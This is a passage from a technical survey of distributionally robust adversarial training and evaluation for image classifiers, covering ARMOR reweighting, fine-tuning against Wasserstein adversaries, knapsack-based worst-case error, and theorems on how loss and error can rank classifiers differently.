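The robust surrogates $\phi_\gamma$ are the same as in WRM's dual, but they are combined by a soft maximum over the data points instead of an average. (Sinkhorn methods instead take a soft maximum over noisy copies of one data point.) During training, each data point gets a weight proportional to $e^{\phi_\gamma/\gamma}$.

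Suppose three data points have surrogates of 0.1, 0.7 and 2 at $\gamma=1$. Their weights are about 11%, 19% and 70%, instead of a third each. If the surrogates were the same at $\gamma=5$, the weights would be about 28%, 31% and 41%. The penalty controls both parts of the attack. A larger penalty keeps the weights more even and the inputs closer to where they started.

A related family, the $\alpha$-divergences, can give some data points zero weight. At $\alpha=2$, each point's weight is proportional to how far its surrogate exceeds a learned threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the three weights become 0%, 12% and 88%. Training then ignores the first point unless its surrogate later rises above the threshold.

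The method adds little computation because it introduces at most two extra numbers into the optimisation. Birrell and Ebrahimi call it ARMOR and combine it with existing losses. On MNIST, under projected gradient attacks, the best version of ARMOR reached 98.1% accuracy, compared with 97.1% for standard adversarial training.

On 225 of the 10,000 test digits, at least one of three robust networks failed and at least one succeeded. ARMOR got 88% of these digits right and standard adversarial training got 44%. The difference is 98 digits, which is the same one percentage point of the full test set. It looks larger here because the percentages are out of 225.

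The CIFAR experiments follow Bui and colleagues' settings. Attacks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, have a maximum-norm radius of 0.01, about a third of the radius for CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracies under AutoAttack.

| Data set and base method | Hard ball | Softened ball, from Bui and colleagues | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 42.5% | 44.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 49.1% | 49.9% | 51.8% |
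| CIFAR-10, MART | 48.2% | 49.1% | 50.6% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 39.3% | 41.9% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 46.7% | 47.8% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 44.8% | 48.5% | 50.2% |

For TRADES and MART, ARMOR keeps the hard ball and adds only the reweighting, so the first column is the proper baseline. ARMOR improves on it by 2.7 and 2.4 points on CIFAR-10. In the two rows labelled "standard", ARMOR combines reweighting with the softened ball, so the second column should be the baseline.

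Most of the apparent CIFAR-10 gain over that baseline, however, comes from rerunning it. When Birrell and Ebrahimi ran the softened-ball method themselves, it reached 48.4% instead of the published 44.8%, while its clean accuracy was 81.7% instead of 86.4%. Reweighting adds only 0.2 points to their own run. The 3.6-point difference between the two runs is larger than the CIFAR-10 gain for either TRADES or MART. The other baselines come from Bui and colleagues' table, so the gains over them might partly reflect differences in training or in when it was stopped. Reweighting looks promising because accuracy rises in every row, but the size of its benefit is uncertain.

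Some of the robustness also trades off against clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, for example, ARMOR with MART classifies 65.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 68.1% for MART alone. Concentrating on the hardest examples may well cause this, because the others then have less influence on the weights.

### Fine-tuning robust networks

Bai and colleagues (2025) start with five networks that already resist pointwise attacks and train each for up to 20 more epochs (passes through the data). They train against the order-2, maximum-norm distributional adversary described earlier, with a radius of $8/255$.

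The training objective resembles TRADES. It adds the clean cross-entropy to six times the cross-entropy between the predictions at the original and the perturbed image. The attack uses a different loss, called ReDLR, which depends on the logits. For a correctly classified image it is

$$-\frac{\text{largest logit}-\text{second largest}}{\text{largest logit}-\text{third largest}},$$

and for a misclassified image it is zero. Logits of 5, 4 and 1 give a loss of $-0.25$, for example, and the attacker tries to raise this to zero. Once an image is wrong, the loss is flat and the attacker has no reason to move it farther. WRM's adversary, by contrast, can spend much of its budget on such images. The flatness would be a drawback when updating the weights, because the network has to learn from its mistakes, so that step uses cross-entropy.

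To avoid projecting the perturbations of the whole data set at once, Bai and colleagues give each batch its own budget. Let $G$ be the root-mean-square size of the attack loss's input gradients over the training set, and $G_B$ the same quantity over one batch. The batch gets the radius

$$\varepsilon_B=\varepsilon\,\frac{G_B}{G},$$

and the attack projects its perturbations onto a ball of that radius for the batch alone. If the batches are of equal size and the weights stay fixed, the squares of these radii average to $\varepsilon^2$, so the attack on the whole data set stays within its budget. The value of $G$ changes with every update of the weights, so the algorithm estimates it from a random tenth of the training images.

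Bai and colleagues used the original CIFAR-10 images, 40,000 for training and 10,000 for choosing the best epoch. They tried eight configurations per network, varying two step sizes and whether to retrain the whole network or only its last layer. This table gives the configuration with the highest accuracy under the distributional attack.

| Starting network | Clean accuracy | Pointwise attack | Distributional attack |
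|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.9% → 83.7% | 57.1% → 60.0% | 43.0% → 50.5% |
| Trained with data filtering, 2024 | 86.5% → 85.4% | 60.1% → 62.1% | 43.8% → 53.4% |
| Extra real images, 2020 | 89.5% → 85.9% | 66.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 52.1% |
| 20 million synthetic images, 200 epochs, 2023 | 92.2% → 88.9% | 70.9% → 68.7% | 53.2% → 58.0% |
| 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 epochs, 2023 | 92.4% → 91.5% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 52.1% → 55.9% |

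Fine-tuning raised accuracy under the distributional attack for all five networks, by 1.2 to 9.7 points. Under pointwise attacks, the two networks trained without extra data also improved, but the other three lost 1.4 to 3.1 points. Bai and colleagues say that fine-tuning maintains pointwise robustness, which is true of only two of the five networks. They suggest that fine-tuning on the original images alone may have caused the loss, and that training from scratch against both adversaries might avoid it.

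The results are sensitive to the fine-tuning configuration. For the network trained with extra real images, only one of the eight configurations improved accuracy under the distributional attack. For the network trained with 200 epochs of synthetic data, retraining every layer with the larger learning rate cut that accuracy from 53.2% to about 19%. The best result for each network therefore shows what fine-tuning can achieve with some search, and a single attempt could easily do worse.

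The comparison before and after fine-tuning uses the same network and attack, but the fine-tuned network has had extra training. Isolating the effect of the distributional adversary would require also fine-tuning the same networks for 20 epochs against a pointwise adversary. The test attack also closely resembles the training attack, since both use projected gradient steps on ReDLR. A different distributional attack might expose weaknesses that this one does not.

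### Attack strength and the effect of more data

The five starting networks come from RobustBench, a public benchmark that ranks networks by their accuracy under standard attacks. Bai and colleagues chose fairly small architectures because they had limited computing power. The networks' starting figures therefore show how well standard adversarial training and its variants do at that size, not the best results in the ranking.

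Their attacks take 20 steps and are weaker than AutoAttack. For example, the 2019 TRADES network has 57.1% accuracy under the 20-step pointwise attack, but Bui and colleagues list 53.1% for it under AutoAttack. This four-point gap is larger than either of the pointwise gains from fine-tuning. The results of 62.1% for fine-tuning in one study and 54.5% for the softened ball in the other therefore don't show that fine-tuning is almost eight points better.

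Even in 2022, the softened ball did not have the best result among comparable networks. Bui and colleagues acknowledged that RobustBench listed 56.2% for a combination of AWP and TRADES, above their own best of 54.5%, although they questioned whether it was a suitable reference.

The effect of extra data is easier to see because Bai and colleagues attacked all five starting networks in the same way. Under pointwise attacks, the networks trained with 20 million synthetic images were almost 14 points more accurate than the original TRADES network, despite being somewhat smaller. Other training improvements account for part of this difference, but it is several times larger than the gains from softening the ball or reweighting.

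Under the distributional attack, changing the adversary can help about as much as adding data. After fine-tuning, the 2024 network without extra data reached 53.4%, slightly more than either network with 20 million synthetic images had before fine-tuning. Under the pointwise attack, it was still almost nine points behind them. Someone who expects an attacker to concentrate on the most vulnerable images would therefore rank these networks differently from someone who uses the usual benchmark.

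Most earlier studies could not have revealed this difference. Bai and colleagues (2023) point out that even researchers who motivated their training methods with a distributional adversary evaluated them with pointwise attacks. Sinha and colleagues are a partial exception because they also measured losses and errors under penalised attacks, but their main comparison with standard adversarial training used a fixed radius for every image.

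## How do adversarially trained classifiers fare against a distributional attacker?

Networks near the top of the standard robustness rankings lose far more accuracy to a distributional adversary than to a pointwise one. One large CIFAR-10 network, for example, keeps 71% accuracy under strong pointwise attacks but only 38% under a distributional attack with the same radius. These figures concern the worst-case error, which is the largest share of probability mass that the adversary can get misclassified. WRM's certificate bounds the worst-case loss, so measuring the error takes a different calculation.

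### Worst-case error as a knapsack problem

Suppose a classifier gets four test inputs right, and the nearest misclassified points are at distances of 0.2, 0.4, 1 and 2. A pointwise adversary with radius 0.3 can reach only the first, so it causes 25% error. With the squared cost, the distributional adversary has a budget of $0.3^2=0.09$ and buys the cheapest errors first:

| Distance to nearest error | Cost per unit of mass | Mass moved | Budget used |
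|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The error is 54%. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, derive this rule from Blanchet and Murthy's duality theorem. If input $i$ has mass $p_i$ and its nearest error has transport cost $d_i$, the worst-case error is

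$$\max_{v}\ \sum_i v_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i d_iv_i\le\rho,\qquad 0\le v_i\le p_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the mass that the adversary moves from input $i$. This is a fractional knapsack problem, the task of filling a bag of limited capacity with items that one may cut. Every unit of mass is worth the same, so taking the cheapest first is optimal. Inputs that the classifier already gets wrong cost nothing and go in first. The dual gives the same answer: at $\gamma=1$ it equals $0.09+(0.96+0.84)/4=0.54$.

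For very small budgets $\rho$, the adversary uses the whole budget on the correctly classified input with the lowest transport cost $\eta$, so the worst-case error is the clean error plus $\rho/\eta$. In the example, this holds up to a budget of 0.01. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that, for a finite data set and a small enough budget, the most robust classifier is therefore the one with the largest margin among those that make the fewest errors on the clean data.

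At larger budgets, more inputs affect the worst-case error. In the example, moving the 54% of the mass closest to an error has a transport cost of 0.09, an average of 0.167 per unit of mass. A classifier with a lower worst-case error must have a higher average cost over the 54% of the mass closest to its own errors. (Finance uses the same kind of average, called conditional value-at-risk, for an investment's worst outcomes.) Moving the fourth input's nearest error from distance 2 to distance 20 would greatly increase the average distance over all inputs, but would not change the worst-case error at this budget.

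For a linear classifier with the plain distance as the cost, the nearest error to an input with margin $m$ is $\max(0,m)/\|w\|_*$ away. Rescaling $w$ doesn't change any prediction, so we can choose the scale at which $\|w\|_*$ equals the penalty $\gamma$. Minimising the worst-case error then means minimising

$$\varepsilon\|w\|_*+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\min\big(1,\max(0,1-m_i)\big).$$

The function inside the sum is the ramp loss. It resembles the hinge loss but stops rising once the classifier gets the input wrong, so one badly misclassified input can't dominate training. In Ho-Nguyen and Wright's experiments with mislabelled points, it was more robust than the hinge loss. The objective isn't convex, but standard descent methods appeared to find its global minimum. The paper proves that this minimum is the only stationary point for a certain class of spherically symmetric distributions.

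### Attacks and certificates bound the error from opposite sides

The knapsack problem takes almost no time to solve once the distances are available, but computing the exact distances is usually impractical for a deep network. Any misclassified point that an attack finds is at least as far away as the nearest misclassified point, so solving the problem with the attack's distances gives a lower bound on the worst-case error. Using certified radii as the distances gives an upper bound.

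Suppose an attack on the four inputs finds errors at distances 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2.5, and a certificate guarantees radii of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. At a budget of 0.09, the attack's distances give an error of 51% and the certified radii give 68%. The true error is 54%, which lies between the two.

### A gradient attack on the whole test set

Bai and colleagues (2023) built what they believe to be the first attack for distributional threat models. It is a version of projected gradient ascent in which all the test images share one budget. At order 2, each step moves image $i$ by

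$$\alpha\,\frac{\|g_i\|_*}{G}\,u_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss at the image, $G$ is the root-mean-square gradient norm over the test set, and $u_i$ is the unit-length move that raises the loss fastest. This is Staib and Jegelka's allocation rule for linear losses, applied at every step. At order infinity and with the maximum norm, the method is ordinary projected gradient ascent.

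The projection step scales all the perturbations by the same factor so that their root-mean-square size fits within the radius. The Wasserstein distance depends on whichever matching between original and perturbed images makes the distance smallest, and that matching might pair an image with another image's perturbed version. Finding it took too much computation, so Bai and colleagues pair each image with its own perturbed version. This can overstate the distance but never understate it, so the attack stays within the radius.

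The choice of loss mattered a great deal. Cross-entropy and the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), a loss common in pointwise attacks, both keep rising after an image is misclassified, so the attacker wastes budget on that image. The ReDLR loss from the fine-tuning experiments avoids this. The table gives average accuracies for leading CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench.

| Norm and radius | Pointwise, AutoAttack | Distributional, cross-entropy | Distributional, DLR | Distributional, ReDLR |
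|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, 8/255 | 57.7% | 61.3% | 79.0% | 45.5% |
| Euclidean, 1/2 | 75.8% | 74.6% | 78.7% | 61.7% |

At the same radius, a distributional adversary can always do at least as much damage as a pointwise one. The 61.3% and 79.0% in the first row are therefore the result of weak attacks rather than robust networks. Only ReDLR produced the large drop in accuracy expected from the theory.

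The drop also varies between networks. These three have the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, and the radius is 8/255 in the maximum norm:

| Network | Clean | Pointwise attack | Distributional attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, synthetic data | 93.3% | 70.7% | 55.2% |
| 2021, extra data | 92.2% | 66.6% | 48.0% |
| 2021, synthetic data | 88.7% | 66.1% | 59.3% |

The two 2021 networks have almost equal accuracy under pointwise attacks but differ by 11 points under the distributional one. The network in the last row has the lowest pointwise accuracy and the highest distributional accuracy. This is good evidence that a pointwise ranking can't replace a distributional one. However, the last column gives only upper bounds on accuracy, so a better attack might change the order again.

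### Quick estimates without a full attack

Running these attacks with 50 steps took between 1 and 12 hours per network on a single graphics processor. Bai and colleagues therefore also estimate the remaining accuracy from the loss. Let $C$ and $W$ be the network's average losses on the images it gets right and wrong. If every image that crosses the boundary raises the loss by about $W-C$, then

$$\text{drop in accuracy}\ \lesssim\ \frac{\text{worst-case loss}-\text{clean loss}}{W-C}.$$

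With $C=0.3$, $W=2.3$ and a worst-case increase of 0.1 in the average loss, accuracy can fall by about 5 percentage points. The first-order expansion from the section on regularisers gives the worst-case increase without a search.

The estimate could be wrong because an image just across the decision boundary usually has a much lower loss than a typical error, so the same rise in loss could come from many more mistakes. The theorem avoids this by assuming that no allowed attack changes the distribution of the correctly classified images, or that of the misclassified ones, by more than a negligible fraction of the radius. This assumption is very hard to satisfy, since even an attack that shifts every correctly classified image by the full radius without changing any predictions violates it. The case for the estimate is therefore mostly empirical.

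The estimates took between 0.2 and 1.5 seconds for a batch of 100 images, while AutoAttack took between 175 and 2,369 seconds. The method also gives an upper bound on accuracy, which is valid because it comes from an actual one-step attack. For the 2023 network at a distributional radius of 1/255, the method estimates that the network keeps between 86% and 98% of its clean accuracy. It kept 97% under the full attack.

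The estimated lower bound is less reliable at larger radii. At a pointwise radius of 8/255, it was wrong for some networks because it exceeded their measured accuracy under AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that, for most of the networks, the linear approximation is not accurate at this radius. At smaller radii, a bound that stays below the measured accuracy is only partial evidence that the bound is valid, since the true accuracy may be lower than the measured accuracy.

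### Finding the nearest errors first

Le and colleagues return to the knapsack formulation and split the attack into two stages. The first stage looks for a nearby error for each correctly classified image, without deciding whether moving that image is worth the cost:

1. Pick the wrong labels with the highest logits: three for CIFAR-10, five for CIFAR-100 and ten for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.
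2. For each of these labels, move the image in steps of $\varepsilon/4$ in the direction that raises the label's logit fastest relative to the correct one. Stop at the first misclassified point or after 16 steps.
3. Bisect the last step eight times to get very close to the boundary, and keep the misclassified end.
4. Of the errors found, keep the nearest.

Sixteen steps can move an image up to four times the radius from its starting point. That range doesn't need to be searched in a pointwise attack, but a distributional adversary can move some images that far if it moves others only a short distance.

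The second stage sets how much of each image's mass to move. This is the fractional knapsack problem when each image has a single error point, and a linear program when it has several candidates. The linear program can also combine points from different attacks. The resulting distribution is always within budget, so its error is a lower bound on the worst-case error.

The experiments used the maximum norm, with a radius of 8/255 for the two CIFAR data sets and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table shows average accuracies at order 2. It leaves out an undefended CIFAR-10 network, which had zero accuracy under every distributional attack and lowers the averages that Le and colleagues report.

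| Networks | Clean | Bai and colleagues' attack | Same attack, with extra candidates and optimised mass | New search, with optimised mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nine | 90.0% | 50.6% | 37.4% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-100, four | 71.8% | 23.2% | 14.2% | 9.1% |
| ImageNet, four | 69.0% | 35.1% | 25.1% | 17.7% |

The results in the first and second attack columns differ for several reasons. Le and colleagues also ran the earlier attack at four times the radius, refined the errors by bisection, and then chose which images to move. Bisection alone lowered average accuracy by 3 to 20 points at orders 1 and 2, depending on the attack and data set. This makes sense because an attack that overshoots the boundary wastes budget that could produce another error.

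The new search gave the lowest accuracy at order 2, or tied for it, on all 18 networks tested, including the undefended one. The 2023 network from the earlier comparison fell to 38.3% accuracy. Le and colleagues had measured 55.6% with the earlier attack, which therefore understated the network's error by more than 17 points. The experiment did not include the two 2021 networks, so we don't know whether the ranking would still be reversed under the stronger attack.

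A rough calculation suggests why accuracy falls so far. The 2023 network gets 7% of clean images wrong, and pointwise attacks find errors within the radius for another 22%. In units of $\varepsilon^2$, the distributional budget is 1, and moving that 22% uses at most 0.22 of it. If the next-nearest errors are at a distance of $1.5\varepsilon$, the remaining 0.78 is enough to move $0.78/1.5^2$, or about 35%, of the images. That would leave 36% accuracy, close to the measured 38.3%. With the next errors at $2\varepsilon$, accuracy would be about 51%. The measured result is therefore consistent with many images having an error not far outside the radius. Standard adversarial training may well produce such networks, since its objective does not penalise errors beyond the radius.

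These accuracies are still only upper bounds, and there is direct evidence that some of the distances are too large. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, AutoAttack reduced pointwise accuracy to 55.5%, but the new search reduced it only to 58.5%. So for at least 3% of the images, AutoAttack found an error within the radius and the new search did not. Adding AutoAttack's points to the candidates could lower the 25.2% accuracy measured for this network at order 2, but not raise it. However, AutoAttack took about 26 times as long on this network.

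On the other hand, the attack may be stronger than one a real attacker could carry out, because the published algorithm has no step to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Unless the code adds one, some attack points may not be valid images.

*Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, 2025) uses a different method to reduce the wasted budget. It adds an entropy term to the transport problem and subtracts a penalty for attacks that mainly raise the loss on images that are already misclassified, so the objective is a difference of two convex functions. Like the flat part of ReDLR, the penalty steers the attack towards new errors.

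### Loss and error can rank classifiers differently

All these attacks have to correct for the difference between raising the loss and causing errors. Le and colleagues prove two theorems about how this difference affects comparisons between classifiers. Both hold at every order, including infinity, so they also apply to the pointwise adversary of standard adversarial training.

The first theorem asks which losses always rank classifiers by worst-case loss in the same order as by worst-case error. If the ranking must agree for every pair of classifiers, every finite data set and every positive radius, the loss must have the form

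$$\ell=b_y+a\cdot\mathbf 1\{\text{the classifier is wrong}\},\qquad a>0,$$

where $b_y$ may depend on the label but not on the classifier. In other words, the loss must be the error itself, apart from its scale and a constant for each label.

The main idea of the proof is that such a loss can't be lower for correct predictions made with more confidence. If it were, a classifier with a few errors could have a lower average loss than a less confident one with none, as in the earlier comparison of two networks by cross-entropy. Similar arguments show that all errors must have the same loss and that the difference in loss between a correct and an incorrect prediction must be the same for every label.

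The second theorem shows that, at any positive radius, a classifier with a worst-case error arbitrarily close to 100% can have a lower worst-case cross-entropy loss than a classifier with zero worst-case error on the same data set. The same is true of the DLR, logistic, exponential and hinge losses.

The construction at order 2 is simple enough to follow with numbers. Take two classes, a radius of 1 and a single data point at 0:

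- Classifier A gives the correct label a probability of 0.999 everywhere except at one point, at a distance of $1/\sqrt{0.99}\approx1.005$, where it gives both labels 0.5. A tie counts as an error. The adversary can afford to move exactly 99% of the mass there, so the worst-case error is 99%. The worst-case loss is $0.99\ln2$ plus a negligible amount, or 0.686.
- Classifier B gives the correct label a probability of 0.501 everywhere. It never makes an error, but its loss is always 0.691.

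Classifier A has the lower cross-entropy loss, and the gap can be much larger with more classes. With ten, for example, B could give the correct label a probability of 0.11, split the rest evenly among the other labels and still make no errors, but its loss would be 2.2.

Both classifiers are artificial, so Le and colleagues also looked for disagreements between trained CIFAR-10 networks. They compared a ResNet-18 with eight other networks under their attack. One of the eight had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy loss than the ResNet-18 at each of the orders 1, 2 and infinity. So the problem occurs in practice, but this small sample doesn't suggest that it is very common. The losses and errors were found by an attack, and the true worst-case values might rank the networks differently. A second set of examples, each using one specially selected image as the entire data set, shows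 only that complete reversals are possible with real networks.

### What this means for training on cross-entropy

Dividing the certified loss by $\ln2$ still gives a valid upper bound on error, despite both theorems. In the two-class example, this bound is about 99% for classifier A, which is almost exactly its true error. For classifier B the bound is 99.7%, which is valid but useless.

The bound also limits how bad a wrong ranking can be. If classifier A has a lower worst-case loss than classifier B, A's worst-case error is less than B's worst-case loss divided by $\ln2$. When B's loss is 0.69, this limit is nearly 100%, so it rules out very little. When B's loss is 0.07, A's error must be below about 10%, even if B's error is much lower. A worst-case loss close to zero therefore guarantees a low worst-case error.

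The theorems are about arbitrary pairs of classifiers, not the ones that training finds. Researchers usually justify a training loss by showing that it is consistent, meaning that classifiers whose loss approaches the lowest value any classifier can reach also approach the lowest possible error. A consistent loss can still rank two imperfect classifiers wrongly. A real network also can't represent every classifier, and this can matter a great deal. Le and colleagues cite an older result by Ben-David and co-workers that, among linear classifiers, the one that minimises a convex loss can have an error close to 100% even when another has an error close to zero.

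Cross-entropy remains useful for updating the weights because classification error has no useful gradient. The theorems are more relevant to choosing between finished networks, or between versions of a network saved during training. If the aim is few errors under a distributional attack, comparing worst-case errors is safer than comparing worst-case losses. Le and colleagues' attack similarly uses the logits to search for candidate points and the classification error to decide which images to move.
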